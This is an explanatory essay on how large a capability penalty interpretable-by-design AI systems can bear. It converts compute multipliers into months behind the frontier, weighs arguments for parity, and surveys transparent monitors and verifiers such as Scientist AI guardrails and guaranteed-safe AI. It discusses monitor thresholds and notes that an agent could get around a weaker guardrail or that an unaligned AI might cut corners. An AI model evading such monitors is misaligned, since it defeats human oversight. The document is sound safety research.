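# How large a capability penalty interpretable-by-design AI systems can afford

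## What a capability penalty is and how to measure it

Interpretable-by-design AI systems are machine-learning systems that developers build or train so that people can understand their internal workings. Developers usually train a large neural network on a lot of data instead, and the result performs well, but not even the developer can fully explain it. The network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, using numerical weights that are set automatically during training. A modern language model has billions of these weights. The neurons in a trained network tend to activate in patterns that match no human concept.

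Much interpretability research tries to work out how an already trained, opaque network computes its outputs. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, points out that existing methods produce readable explanations by abstracting away computations that researchers only partly understand, so an explanation may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the network. Designing for interpretability avoids some of this difficulty by constraining the network before or during training. The constraint removes options that training would otherwise use, so the resulting system usually performs worse or costs more than an unconstrained one.

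A capability penalty is the performance a system loses, or the extra resources it needs, because it is interpretable. It is one kind of "alignment tax", the general term for the performance or resources given up to make an AI system behave as people intend. How large a penalty is acceptable depends on what the system is for, and can't be determined without a unit for measuring it.

### How much a reader can see

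"Interpretable" covers a wide range of designs. Models near the weak end, such as the 8-billion-parameter language model Steerling-8B, attach readable labels to the last stage of the computation. Steerling-8B's concept module sits between the main body of the network and the final layer, which scores every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one). According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the module rewrites the network's internal state as a sum of three parts: known concepts, which have human-readable labels; unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels; and a residual for the rest. Because the final layer is linear, each token's score splits exactly into a contribution from each part.

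A reader can therefore see, for instance, that a concept about contract law pushed the model towards a particular word, but not how the ordinary layers beneath the module determined that the concept applied. Steerling-8B was nonetheless the largest publicly available interpretable-by-design language model when *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) appeared.

Researchers seeking the strongest form of interpretability try to account for a model's whole computation. Gao and colleagues train weight-sparse models, networks with almost all weights set to zero; in the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For a given task, they then prune every part the task does not need, leaving a circuit small enough to trace by hand. The circuit for closing a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron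 detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies that information to the place where the string ends. The researchers treat small circuits only as a proxy for human understanding.

Measured penalties vary widely. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a small, fixed offset in scaling from adding a concept module, while Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more training and inference compute. These penalties are for different kinds of interpretability, because the concept module's labelled final stage explains far less than a circuit traced through a weight-sparse model.

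### Three taxes and three kinds of competitiveness

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, described three burdens of aligning an AI system. A performance tax is a drop in performance compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, in researcher time, computation and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to make a pretrained model (one that has finished its main training on text) sufficiently aligned.

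Leike's examples come from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. He roughly guessed that developing it cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The sequence of steps took about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time he wrote, OpenAI could repeat it in about three.

The third of these categories is an awkward fit for designs that shape the main training run. Leike measures time from the point when a pretrained model exists, but a weight-sparse model needs a new training run, and any delay in that run would not be counted. For interpretable-by-design systems, a more useful starting point is the frontier, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given date.

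*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three ways a system can be competitive with its rivals, each a matter of degree. A system is performance-competitive if its "ability to perform relevant tasks" compares well with theirs, cost-competitive if it "costs less to build and/or operate" than they do, and date-competitive if it is ready sooner or not much later.

He used three scenarios to show that these measures can give different results. In the first, the first system to reach a certain level improves itself so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A rival project loses if its system is 100 days late, even if that system is twice as capable at half the price. In the second, AI systems gradually take over the world economy across several decades, and price and quality decide the outcome while dates hardly matter. In the third, powerful factions compete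 for years through strategy and propaganda, and each needs the most capable advisers it can get, almost regardless of price.

Leike's taxes roughly match these categories, but a developer can often exchange one kind of penalty for another. A lab with a weaker model can improve its performance by using more computation on each answer, which raises the cost. It can also wait until computation is cheaper, which replaces the added cost with a delay. A figure for the penalty therefore means little unless the reader knows what the developer held constant.

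### The units and what each one hides

Loss is the measure closest to training. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in nats, and lower is better. Gao and colleagues use it as their definition of capability. Loss suits research on small models because it changes smoothly with size and computation, so researchers can fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss of larger models. It is less useful to a buyer, who cannot tell from a gap of 0.1 nats which tasks the model will get wrong. Loss also depends on how it is calculated. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* covers ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. The loss for the diffusion models is an estimate of a bound, so losses can be validly compared only within each type.

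The same work gives a way to convert loss into compute. For its ordinary next-token models, the best loss at each budget is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.060. Suppose an interpretable model has a loss r times that of an ordinary model trained on the same budget. The ordinary model could have reached that worse loss with r^(1/0.060) times less compute. A loss 1% higher then corresponds to a factor of about 1.2, a loss 5% higher to about 2.3, and a loss 10% higher to about 4.9. The simple power law leaves out irreducible loss, the floor that no amount of compute removes. Close to that floor, the same gap in loss corresponds to an even larger factor of compute.

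Benchmark scores are easier to relate to actual work, but they compress differences at both ends of the scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function and α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If α(C − D) is 0 for one model and 1 for another, they score 50% and 73%. If both values rise by 4, the scores become 98% and 99%. The apparent penalty falls from 23 points to one, although the capability gap is unchanged. Near-equal scores on an easy benchmark therefore do not demonstrate parity, which is the absence of any meaningful penalty against the best opaque system at the same cost.

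Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting 179 models and 38 benchmarks to a single capability scale. They acknowledge that a single number is a simplification. For example, Claude models do better than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. An interpretable system could likewise perform worse than frontier models on average but match them on one narrow task. Leike defines the performance tax separately for each capability, which allows for that case.

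Leike preferred to measure lost performance in extra inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. If the more aligned model needs T% more inference compute to regain its lost performance, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra compute is best-of-n, in which the model produces n answers and a selection procedure keeps the best. Always running best-of-2 doubles the compute, so the tax is 100%.

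In his next example, Leike miscalculates the tax for running best-of-4 on 10% of tasks as 4 × 10% = 40%. The correct figure is 30%, because best-of-4 adds three runs to the baseline's one, and 10% of 300% is 30%. Equivalently, 90% of tasks at one run and 10% at four average 1.3 runs per task. Leike's 40% counts all four runs as extra, and the same method would give a 200% tax in his best-of-2 example.

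The unit is useful because it converts directly into money. But it assumes that extra inference can recover the lost performance, and best-of-n cannot help when all the answers are wrong or when there is no reliable way to pick out the right one. The unit also leaves out the cost of training.

The compute multiplier is how many times as much training compute an interpretable model needs to match an ordinary model's capability. Anson Ho plots capability against training compute in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Better software shifts the curve to the left, because the same capability now takes less compute. An interpretability constraint shifts it to the right, and the multiplier is the size of that shift.

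A multiplier of m on inference is a tax of 100 × (m − 1)% in Leike's unit. The 100x at the lower end of Gao and colleagues' range becomes a tax of 9,900%.

### From a multiplier to months behind the frontier

The multiplier can usefully be restated as a lag, the number of months by which the interpretable system trails the frontier. Even a multiplier of 100 corresponds to a fairly short lag, because frontier developers increase their compute and improve their software so quickly.

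The conversion uses effective compute, which Ho defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency. Let frontier effective compute grow by a factor g each year. An interpretable system with the same budget and the same software, but with a multiplier of m, performs like an ordinary system with 1/m of the frontier's effective compute. The frontier had that smaller amount at some earlier date. If that date lies L years back, then g^L = m, and so:

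lag in years = ln(m) / ln(g)

The growth rate g combines growth in training compute with gains in software efficiency. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of roughly 3x a year. Together, these rates give 15x a year. At that rate, a multiplier of 2 means a lag of about 3 months, 10 means about 10 months, 100 about 20 months, and 1,000 about 31 months.

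Each further factor of ten adds another ten months. A modest penalty can also matter when the outcome depends on timing. In Kokotajlo's first scenario, a 100-day delay is enough to lose the race, and that corresponds to a multiplier of only about 2.

The software figure is the weakest input. In Ho's compilation of estimates, the main method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 6x a year, and his own best guess is 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even higher rate. It tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given capability level, which is close to what a developer trying to catch up would face. The table gives the lag in months for each of these rates except 50x, assuming training compute grows 5x a year.

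| Compute multiplier | Software 2x a year | 3x | 6x | 10x | 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10x | 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 100x | 24 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| 1,000x | 36 | 31 | 24 | 21 | 15 |

At 6x, a 100x multiplier means a lag of about 16 months instead of 20. The capability gap is the same size, but the frontier covers it in less time, so each month of lag represents more lost capability.

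The estimate for training compute is better supported. Epoch AI also reports that training costs rise 3.5x a year and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips improves by 49% a year, which together imply that training compute grows about 5.2x a year. Company spending suggests similar growth. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Adjusted for cheaper computation, that is roughly 6x and 4.5x growth in compute, although those budgets also cover much besides training.

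Growth in training compute could still slow, because training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely, and the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5x a year. If it slowed to that rate and software kept improving 3x a year, the lag for a 100x multiplier would lengthen to about 27 months.

### What the conversion takes for granted

The most important assumption is that both developers have equal compute budgets. If the frontier developer uses b times as much compute as the interpretable one, the lag becomes ln(m × b) / ln(g), and b can easily outweigh m. Steerling-8B took about 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP to train (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). A hypothetical frontier run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 130 times as much. With g at 15x a year, that difference puts the smaller model about 22 months behind even if interpretability carries no penalty. Comparing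 a small developer's interpretable model with the latest frontier system therefore mostly measures the difference in their budgets.

The two compute budgets must also grow at the same pace for the lag to stay constant. If the interpretable developer's compute grows 3x a year while the frontier's grows 5x, the lag lengthens by a little over two months every year.

The formula also assumes that an interpretable design benefits from every advance in ordinary software. If it benefited from none, the lag would grow by about five months a year at the 3x rate. Ho argues that much of the measured progress may come from better training data, which should help an interpretable model too. But improvements tied to the internals of dense models, ordinary networks in which nearly all weights are nonzero, might not carry over.

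A multiplier may also change with scale. Ho cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16. An interpretability penalty measured on small models could also grow with scale, or shrink, so a measurement at one size is weak evidence about frontier models. Researchers also need to measure how the penalty changes with scale.

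Lag describes when a developer could train an equally capable system, but doesn't include the expense of running it. A design that needs 100 times the inference compute of an equally capable ordinary model still costs 100 times as much to run, however long its developer waits.

Researchers can also measure lag directly, without knowing how much compute each developer used. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies Ho and colleagues' method to continuously updated data, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A model seven points behind therefore trails by about six months. This lag includes the effects of differences in budget and skill. To isolate the part due to interpretability, researchers have to train matched pairs of models.

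### Four roles

The capability penalty a system can tolerate depends on its job. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but that a tax of 10x or even 100x could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. Interpretable systems have been proposed for four jobs. A frontier replacement takes the place of the best opaque systems and serves the same users. A checker watches an opaque system's behaviour or tests its outputs. A narrow component handles one high-stakes task. A research model is studied but never deployed. Each job has its own competitiveness threshold, which is the largest capability penalty at which a system can still do that job.

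## The case that transparent systems must match the frontier

Replacing the best opaque systems is the most demanding of the four jobs. Many people who want a safe alternative argue that it must match those systems' capability, or come very close. Their argument is about how companies buy and build AI, and it applies to any safety measure that reduces capability.

### From the buyer to the race

A company choosing a model to write code or answer customers' questions compares what each model can do with what it costs. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike imagines several developers that start with equally capable pretrained models. One gives up some of a particular capability to make its model better aligned, which gives customers who need that capability a reason to go elsewhere. Many of them use the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's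 servers, and Leike notes that switching between API models costs very little.

The developer that loses customers also has less revenue for its next training run, so it may fall further behind. Its transparent system may survive as a smaller product, but it doesn't displace the opaque ones. Other developers keep training more capable opaque systems, so any danger from those systems remains.

That last step is the most important because it holds even if the transparent system sells well. Suppose it wins 80% of the market despite being weaker. Those sales keep its developer in business, but a rival with the other 20% still has the means and a reason to train a more capable opaque system, as does a government or a well-funded laboratory with no customers.

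Replacing only some opaque systems with transparent ones helps more if the opaque systems fail independently. Suppose ten developers each run one opaque system, and each system has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Replacing five of the ten with safe transparent systems would cut it to about 41%. But developers who use similar methods probably produce systems with similar flaws. In the extreme case, either all ten systems would cause a catastrophe or none would. The argument that transparent systems must match the frontier is strongest in that case, because the risk stays at 10% until the last opaque system is replaced.

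Parity would remove the reward for building opaque systems, though it would not force anyone to stop. A binding rule could stop developers from building them even if transparent systems had a much larger capability penalty. Parity therefore matters most where nobody can enforce such a rule, and Leike limits his claim about competitive markets to those with no "enforcement of universal alignment standards".

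### Leike's 10 per cent

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive because a product that costs 10% more than its rivals could lose many customers in the long run. He measures the tax in inference compute, so it applies to every answer. The same percentage would matter far less in training. With frontier effective compute growing 15x a year, a developer that needed 1.1 times as much training compute would lag by about two weeks.

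Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI launched it with more conservative safety measures than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. Those measures got in the way of some legitimate uses, and Leike counts this as a performance tax. The two competitors became more widely used, though he adds that this is "only correlation", since the products differed in several other ways. One difference is that anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computer.

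The DALL·E 2 example makes it plausible that restrictions drive customers away, but it doesn't support any particular threshold. Nobody measured the size of the penalty, and the restrictions limited what users could ask for, which is different from a general drop in quality. The 10% figure is best read as an informed guess about how sensitive buyers are to price.

### Hubinger's two criteria

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, judged each proposal on two kinds of alignment and two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead". It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do what people want advanced AI to do, such as filling the economic roles they expect artificial general intelligence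 (AGI) to fill.

He thinks a proposal to do nothing is as unacceptable as an unsafe one. Doing nothing can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it leaves the world no better off than it would have been by default. A transparent system too weak for anyone to use doesn't improve on that default either.

The training criterion is looser than parity because it lets the leading developer give up part of its lead. At 15x growth a year, a six-month lead covers a compute multiplier of just under 4, and a one-year lead covers 15. A developer in second place has no lead to give up, so only the leader can accept the penalty under this criterion.

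The performance criterion is harder to meet and can be difficult to judge in advance. One of Hubinger's proposals, imitative amplification, trains a model to imitate a person who can consult that model. He expects the result to be performance-competitive if people can always break a task they can't solve into easier subtasks. It would fail if the hardest problems need flashes of insight that people consulting one another can't reproduce. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which assesses a plan to use text-predicting models safely, uses a similar pair of criteria. A proposal fails its performance criterion if other AI systems would easily outcompete it, so a slightly weaker system could still pass.

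Hubinger also lists three ways a safe system could reduce risk: it could show others how to build safe advanced AI, help with alignment research, or give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The first depends on whether rivals copy the system's safe design. If the leader's system is interpretable because of its architecture, a rival that copies the whole design gets the interpretability too, but the rival can usually drop the constraint that makes the system interpretable. For instance, a developer that copies a weight-sparse model can let the other weights be nonzero and reach the same capability with a hundredth of the compute or less. The larger the capability penalty, the more a rival gains by dropping the constraint.

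### Krueger's car and elephant

A transparent design also has to compete with attempts to reverse-engineer an opaque one. In *Cars and Elephants*, David Krueger (2022) compares this choice to that of someone who wants a safe vehicle and has a broken-down car and a healthy elephant. They could repair the car, or study the elephant until they can make its behaviour safe and predictable. The car stands for systems that engineers assemble from parts they understand, an approach Krueger associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the elephant stands for a trained neural network.

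Krueger's conclusion depends on a condition he calls strong tractability: "We can build interpretable AGI-level systems without sacrificing too much competitiveness." If that is true, he argues, there must be simple principles behind intelligence that people can recognise. He sees no reason to expect extracting those principles from a network to be easier than building them in. If there are no such principles, we shouldn't expect reverse-engineering to produce safe, competitive systems either.

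Krueger's endorsement of transparent design is tentative. He doubts even weak tractability, the claim that people could fully understand an AGI-level system given the right instructions and tools. When a commenter, Aaron Scher, summarised the post as saying that building from the ground up "will be better", Krueger changed this to "may be better". In a follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, he wrote that arguments from competitiveness favour reverse-engineering while those from safety favour engineering, and suggested working from both ends. Reverse-engineering has the commercial advantage because it starts with a network that already performs well.

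Other researchers questioned the analogy in the comments under Krueger's original post. John Wentworth replied that nobody yet knows the principles needed to build the engine, so there is no broken car to repair, and that people study the elephant to learn those principles. Neel Nanda thought researchers might be able to explain a network as a combination of understandable pieces without being able to choose and assemble those pieces themselves. Krueger answered that researchers still have to find the pieces inside the network, which may be no easier than assembling them.

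Nanda's objection is more damaging to hand-built systems than to the designs developers have since trained. In a weight-sparse model, training still finds and assembles the components, so nobody has to know in advance how to build them, and the sparsity constraint makes them easier for people to see. The constraint does require more compute, so developers have to measure whether the approach is competitive.

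### Is the market that unforgiving?

The claim that a small penalty is fatal depends on an efficient market, in which buyers notice every difference and sellers have no slack. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, some of them backed by very profitable companies. These developers can absorb costs that would ruin a small seller, and an early price war may give way to a comfortable oligopoly. This is a good reason to doubt that 10% is a firm limit. It is a weaker reply to the race argument, because a company rich enough to subsidize a transparent system can also fund an opaque one that makes no money.

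A related objection is that buyers don't want every capability. An AI system that can plan over thousands of years is worth no more to today's customers than one that plans over months, so a developer could limit planning to months without losing sales. Some constraints even add value. InstructGPT's training narrowed the range of text it would produce, and Leike reports that people on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

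Such constraints work because they remove something specific that customers don't miss. Weight sparsity restricts the whole network, so it also makes the model worse at the tasks customers pay for. The measured penalty for a concept module is much smaller, partly because the module restricts only the last stage. A buyer might pay extra for interpretability itself, but a seller who depends on that demand is no longer competing on capability alone.

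### Can the penalty be negative?

*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* presents alignment research as a likely source of competitive advantage, and some results support this. Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had found training methods that improved scores on safety benchmarks "while preserving capability". The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

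*Selective Generalization* (Clarke, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results. It tested seven ways to stop a model from picking up unwanted behaviour while it learns something new, and found a consistent trade-off between capability and alignment. A simple penalty on drift in the model's outputs on alignment data worked better than more sophisticated methods, but it did not remove the trade-off.

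The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. InstructGPT seems to have a negative tax when compared with a raw pretrained model, which isn't trained to help the user. But a developer deciding whether to adopt safety measures would compare it with a model trained only to be helpful, and refusals and other restrictions may still make it less useful than that model. Even if a technique makes every system more capable, including safe ones, an opaque system may still be easier to build.

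All of these results concern training a model to behave differently. They show that safety and capability can improve together, but they are weak evidence about interpretable architectures, which restrict how the model computes.

### A small penalty instead of none

Others accept that the penalty will never be zero and try to keep it small. Human oversight, for example, slows a system down because it has to wait for people. Iterated distillation and amplification is a scheme for building powerful AI by repeatedly training models to imitate people who have AI assistance. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, a participant who was apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he wanted the scheme to match the cost and performance of its rivals to within an overhead of about 10%, but that the best existing implementation was not competitive.

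One researcher is therefore aiming for a level that another thinks may be the limit. The thread also gives a reason why no single percentage can define an acceptable penalty. If AI systems spread gradually through the economy, doubling a system's capability might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter. In a strategic conflict between powerful factions, it might be worth as much as cutting the price to one per cent. A seller could offset a penalty with a discount in the first case, but the same penalty could be decisive in the second.

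Kokotajlo worries that at least one unaligned AI will gain an edge by cutting corners that aligned systems won't. But he thinks a small edge decides the outcome only when competition on cost and performance is extremely intense, and that it takes time to accumulate.

Christiano preferred to compare technologies in steps of 10%, because people can picture spending slightly more on an existing technology but have little idea what spending 1,000 times more would involve. This suggests further caution about large multipliers, since a multiplier of 1,000 is more than 70 such steps compounded. A developer facing a penalty that size cannot make up for it by outspending the frontier a thousandfold, so it has to wait or improve the design.

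### A constant penalty or a growing one

A more modest form of the parity position allows a constant penalty but not a growing one. If the penalty is a constant multiplier and the frontier advances at a steady rate, the transparent system stays a constant time behind the opaque ones and improves as fast as they do.

The alternative is a multiplier that rises with scale. Suppose m = a × C^k, where C is the effective compute used for training, a is a constant and k describes how quickly the penalty grows. The lag formula then becomes:

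lag in years = (ln(a) + k × ln(C)) / ln(g)

Each year ln(C) rises by ln(g), so the lag grows by k years. With k at 0.1, the transparent system falls another 1.2 months behind every year.

If effective compute grows 15x a year, a design with a constant multiplier of 100 stays 20 months behind the frontier. A second design with a multiplier of 2 is only about 3 months behind today, but its k is 0.3, so its lag grows by 3.6 months a year and passes 20 months in just under five years. Someone who compared only today's penalties would choose the second design, which ends up further behind.

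The trend in the penalty can therefore matter more than its starting size, and a single measurement doesn't show the trend. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026) proposes a theoretical way to separate the part of an alignment tax that shrinks as models scale from the part that doesn't. The outlook is worse if, as Krueger's doubts about weak tractability suggest, some intelligent behaviour has no explanation that people can follow. A fully interpretable design might then reach a capability limit that no amount of compute can raise.

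A constant lag is tolerable only if the leader's lead is longer than the lag, or if governments hold opaque systems back for a fixed period, which they could in principle do. Otherwise, the more capable opaque system still arrives first. If a 100-day lead can decide the race, a transparent system that stays 20 months behind will lose even though the lag isn't growing.

The same distinction applies when AI systems do alignment research, where Leike accepts a much larger tax because the work doesn't have to win customers. Suppose the research needed for each new generation of AI would cost 1% of that generation's development budget before any tax. A tax of 1,000% raises the cost to 11%, which a developer could afford. But Leike warns that the research becomes unaffordable if the tax rises much from one generation to the next. If the total cost tripled each time, it would reach 33% of the budget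 in the next generation and 99% in the one after. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out that the tax applies to AI systems doing alignment research but not to those doing capabilities research. Alignment research still has to keep up with capabilities research despite this disadvantage.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that develops theoretical approaches to alignment, tackles the problem through reverse-engineering. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by ARC, researcher Mike Winer describes a plan to track the structure that forms inside a network during training and use it to estimate how often the model would behave catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. He hopes this would produce an aligned system "while paying a manageable alignment tax", but he gives no figure for that tax and is speaking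 for himself.

The Matching Sampling Principle is the closest Winer's account comes to a standard for how much compute analysis should take. ARC compares two ways of estimating a network's average behaviour. Sampling runs the network on many inputs and averages the results, while mechanistic estimation works from the weights, without assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The principle is the conjecture that, for any architecture, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that kind. By this standard, analysing a network of any size would take no more compute than testing it to the same precision.

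ARC has an estimator that beats sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, when their weights are random. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that the estimator must account for. Winer says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving trained networks.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in August 2026, describes the hope that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training. He considers this the riskier of ARC's two main bets, calling it a hypothesis about scaling laws with a less than 50-50 chance of being true. If it is true, the effort needed to explain models could grow no faster than the effort needed to make them more capable. If explanation becomes relatively harder as behaviour grows more complex, the penalty for interpretability rises with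 every generation.

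## The case for transparent monitors and verifiers

A transparent system can check the work of opaque systems instead of competing with them for customers. The opaque system still writes the code or manages the power grid, and the checker determines whether each output is safe to use. The checker needs only enough capability to judge that work reliably, which may be far less than it would need to produce the work itself.

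How much less capable a checker can be than the system it checks depends on how much the checker has to work out for itself. A monitor, which watches another system's behaviour and flags problems, may have to predict what an action would do in the world. A verifier, which checks whether an output meets a stated requirement, may only have to follow a proof that the other system supplies. The capability needed therefore differs greatly between Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which can serve as a monitor, and the guaranteed-safe AI scheme of David Dalrymple and his co-authors, which relies on a verifier.

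### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Bengio thinks the main danger in advanced AI comes from systems that pursue goals of their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that explains the world without trying to change it. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, writes them as readable statements of cause and effect, and weights them by probability. Its inference machine, a neural network, uses these theories to estimate the probability of a given answer to a question. The system treats a written claim as evidence that someone wrote it and infers separately whether it is true, so it can learn from false or manipulative writing without adopting the claims.

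When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail first generates plausible interpretations of the safety rule, because a rule such as "do no harm" is ambiguous. It then estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is above a set threshold. Suppose an agent wants to delete old customer records to free up storage. The deletion is fine if "harm" means only physical injury, but it probably breaks the rule if "harm" includes losing data that someone may need. The guardrail would block the deletion because of the second interpretation alone.

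A later version compares the risk of releasing an output with the risk of withholding it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have the guardrail withhold an output when

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of harm if the system releases the output, p₀ is the probability if it abstains, and α is the threshold. With α set to 2, the guardrail allows an output to multiply the odds of harm by up to about 7.4. It withholds an output that raises the probability from 0.1% to 1%, because that multiplies the odds by about 10.

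Comparing an output's risk with the risk of abstaining prevents the guardrail from refusing everything because the situation is already dangerous. But this makes the test relative, so an output that raises the chance of harm from 50% to 80% would pass at the same α because it only quadruples the odds. Operators would need a stricter threshold where the background risk is high.

Bengio and Cohen tested simple guardrails in an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The agent repeatedly chose among options with unknown rewards (a bandit problem), and some choices could kill it. Strict thresholds eliminated or nearly eliminated deaths, but the agent died often under looser ones. Small permitted risks add up quickly. An agent that takes 20 actions, each with a 10% chance of killing it, has only a 12% chance of surviving.

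Only part of Scientist AI is interpretable by design. People can read its theories and ask for a more detailed justification of any step, but its inference machine is a neural network, and its intuitive answers, which are often more precise, "will generally remain uninterpretable". The case for trusting the inference machine rests mainly on its training. Developers never reward it for what happens after it answers, so nothing in training deliberately pushes its predictions towards a preferred outcome.

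Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", or the agent could easily get around it. This requires near parity in predictive ability, although the guardrail doesn't have to match the agent's price or its skill at carrying out tasks. They also argue that their design could predict as well as a single large network or better, because a theory made of separate causal mechanisms should generalise well. They infer this from the design rather than from measurements. In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing language model to estimate risks and give short explanations, which is quicker but offers weaker assurance.

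In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts its initial funding at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, gives $40 million. Either sum is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Bengio said at the launch that the aim was to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI labs would pay for training at frontier scale.

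In LawZero's formal safety case, released in July 2026, Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and they argue that very few of the predictors training could produce would do this. But they specify only the requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data, not a finished method. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes, which would include a guardrail missing a danger it is too weak to recognise. The safety case therefore supports trusting the monitor's honesty, but it gives no estimate of how much the monitor would catch.

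### Guaranteed-safe AI

A verifier can need far less capability than the system it inspects because that system does most of the problem-solving. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its environment. The verifier checks whether the system, or a particular output, satisfies the specification according to the world model. It may check a complete proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

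One of their examples is translating a program from C to Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to avoid certain kinds of security flaws. The world model covers the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the translation, and once the verifier confirms that it meets the specification, the operators can use it without knowing how the language model produced it.

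Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where testers can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour they haven't yet covered. Testing by experts who try to break a system falls well below that level, because the experts may fail to find a fault.

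The AI system can remain completely opaque under this scheme. People don't need to understand the proof either, as long as they understand the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long. But they need to understand the specification and the world model, because a valid proof is worth little if the specification is wrong or the world model is inaccurate.

An accurate world model is hardest to build where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This keeps the model readable, but a wide range will also prevent the system from taking some actions that would have been safe.

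Small errors in the world model can also undermine a perfect proof. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in 1,000 gives a lower bound of only about 37%. Raising that bound to 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000.

Some critics think the world is too complex to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying AI systems could carry out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only if sufficiently accurate models exist. That is a good reason to think such models are possible. But the scheme needs a model that people can audit, and the model an opaque system relies on may not meet that requirement.

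Finding proofs takes much more capability than checking them. One proposal is that AI systems below human level could automate much of this work at close to expert standard, and that developers could train them only on mathematics and computer science to limit the danger. In practice, general frontier models improved so quickly that a specialised system came to seem unnecessary.

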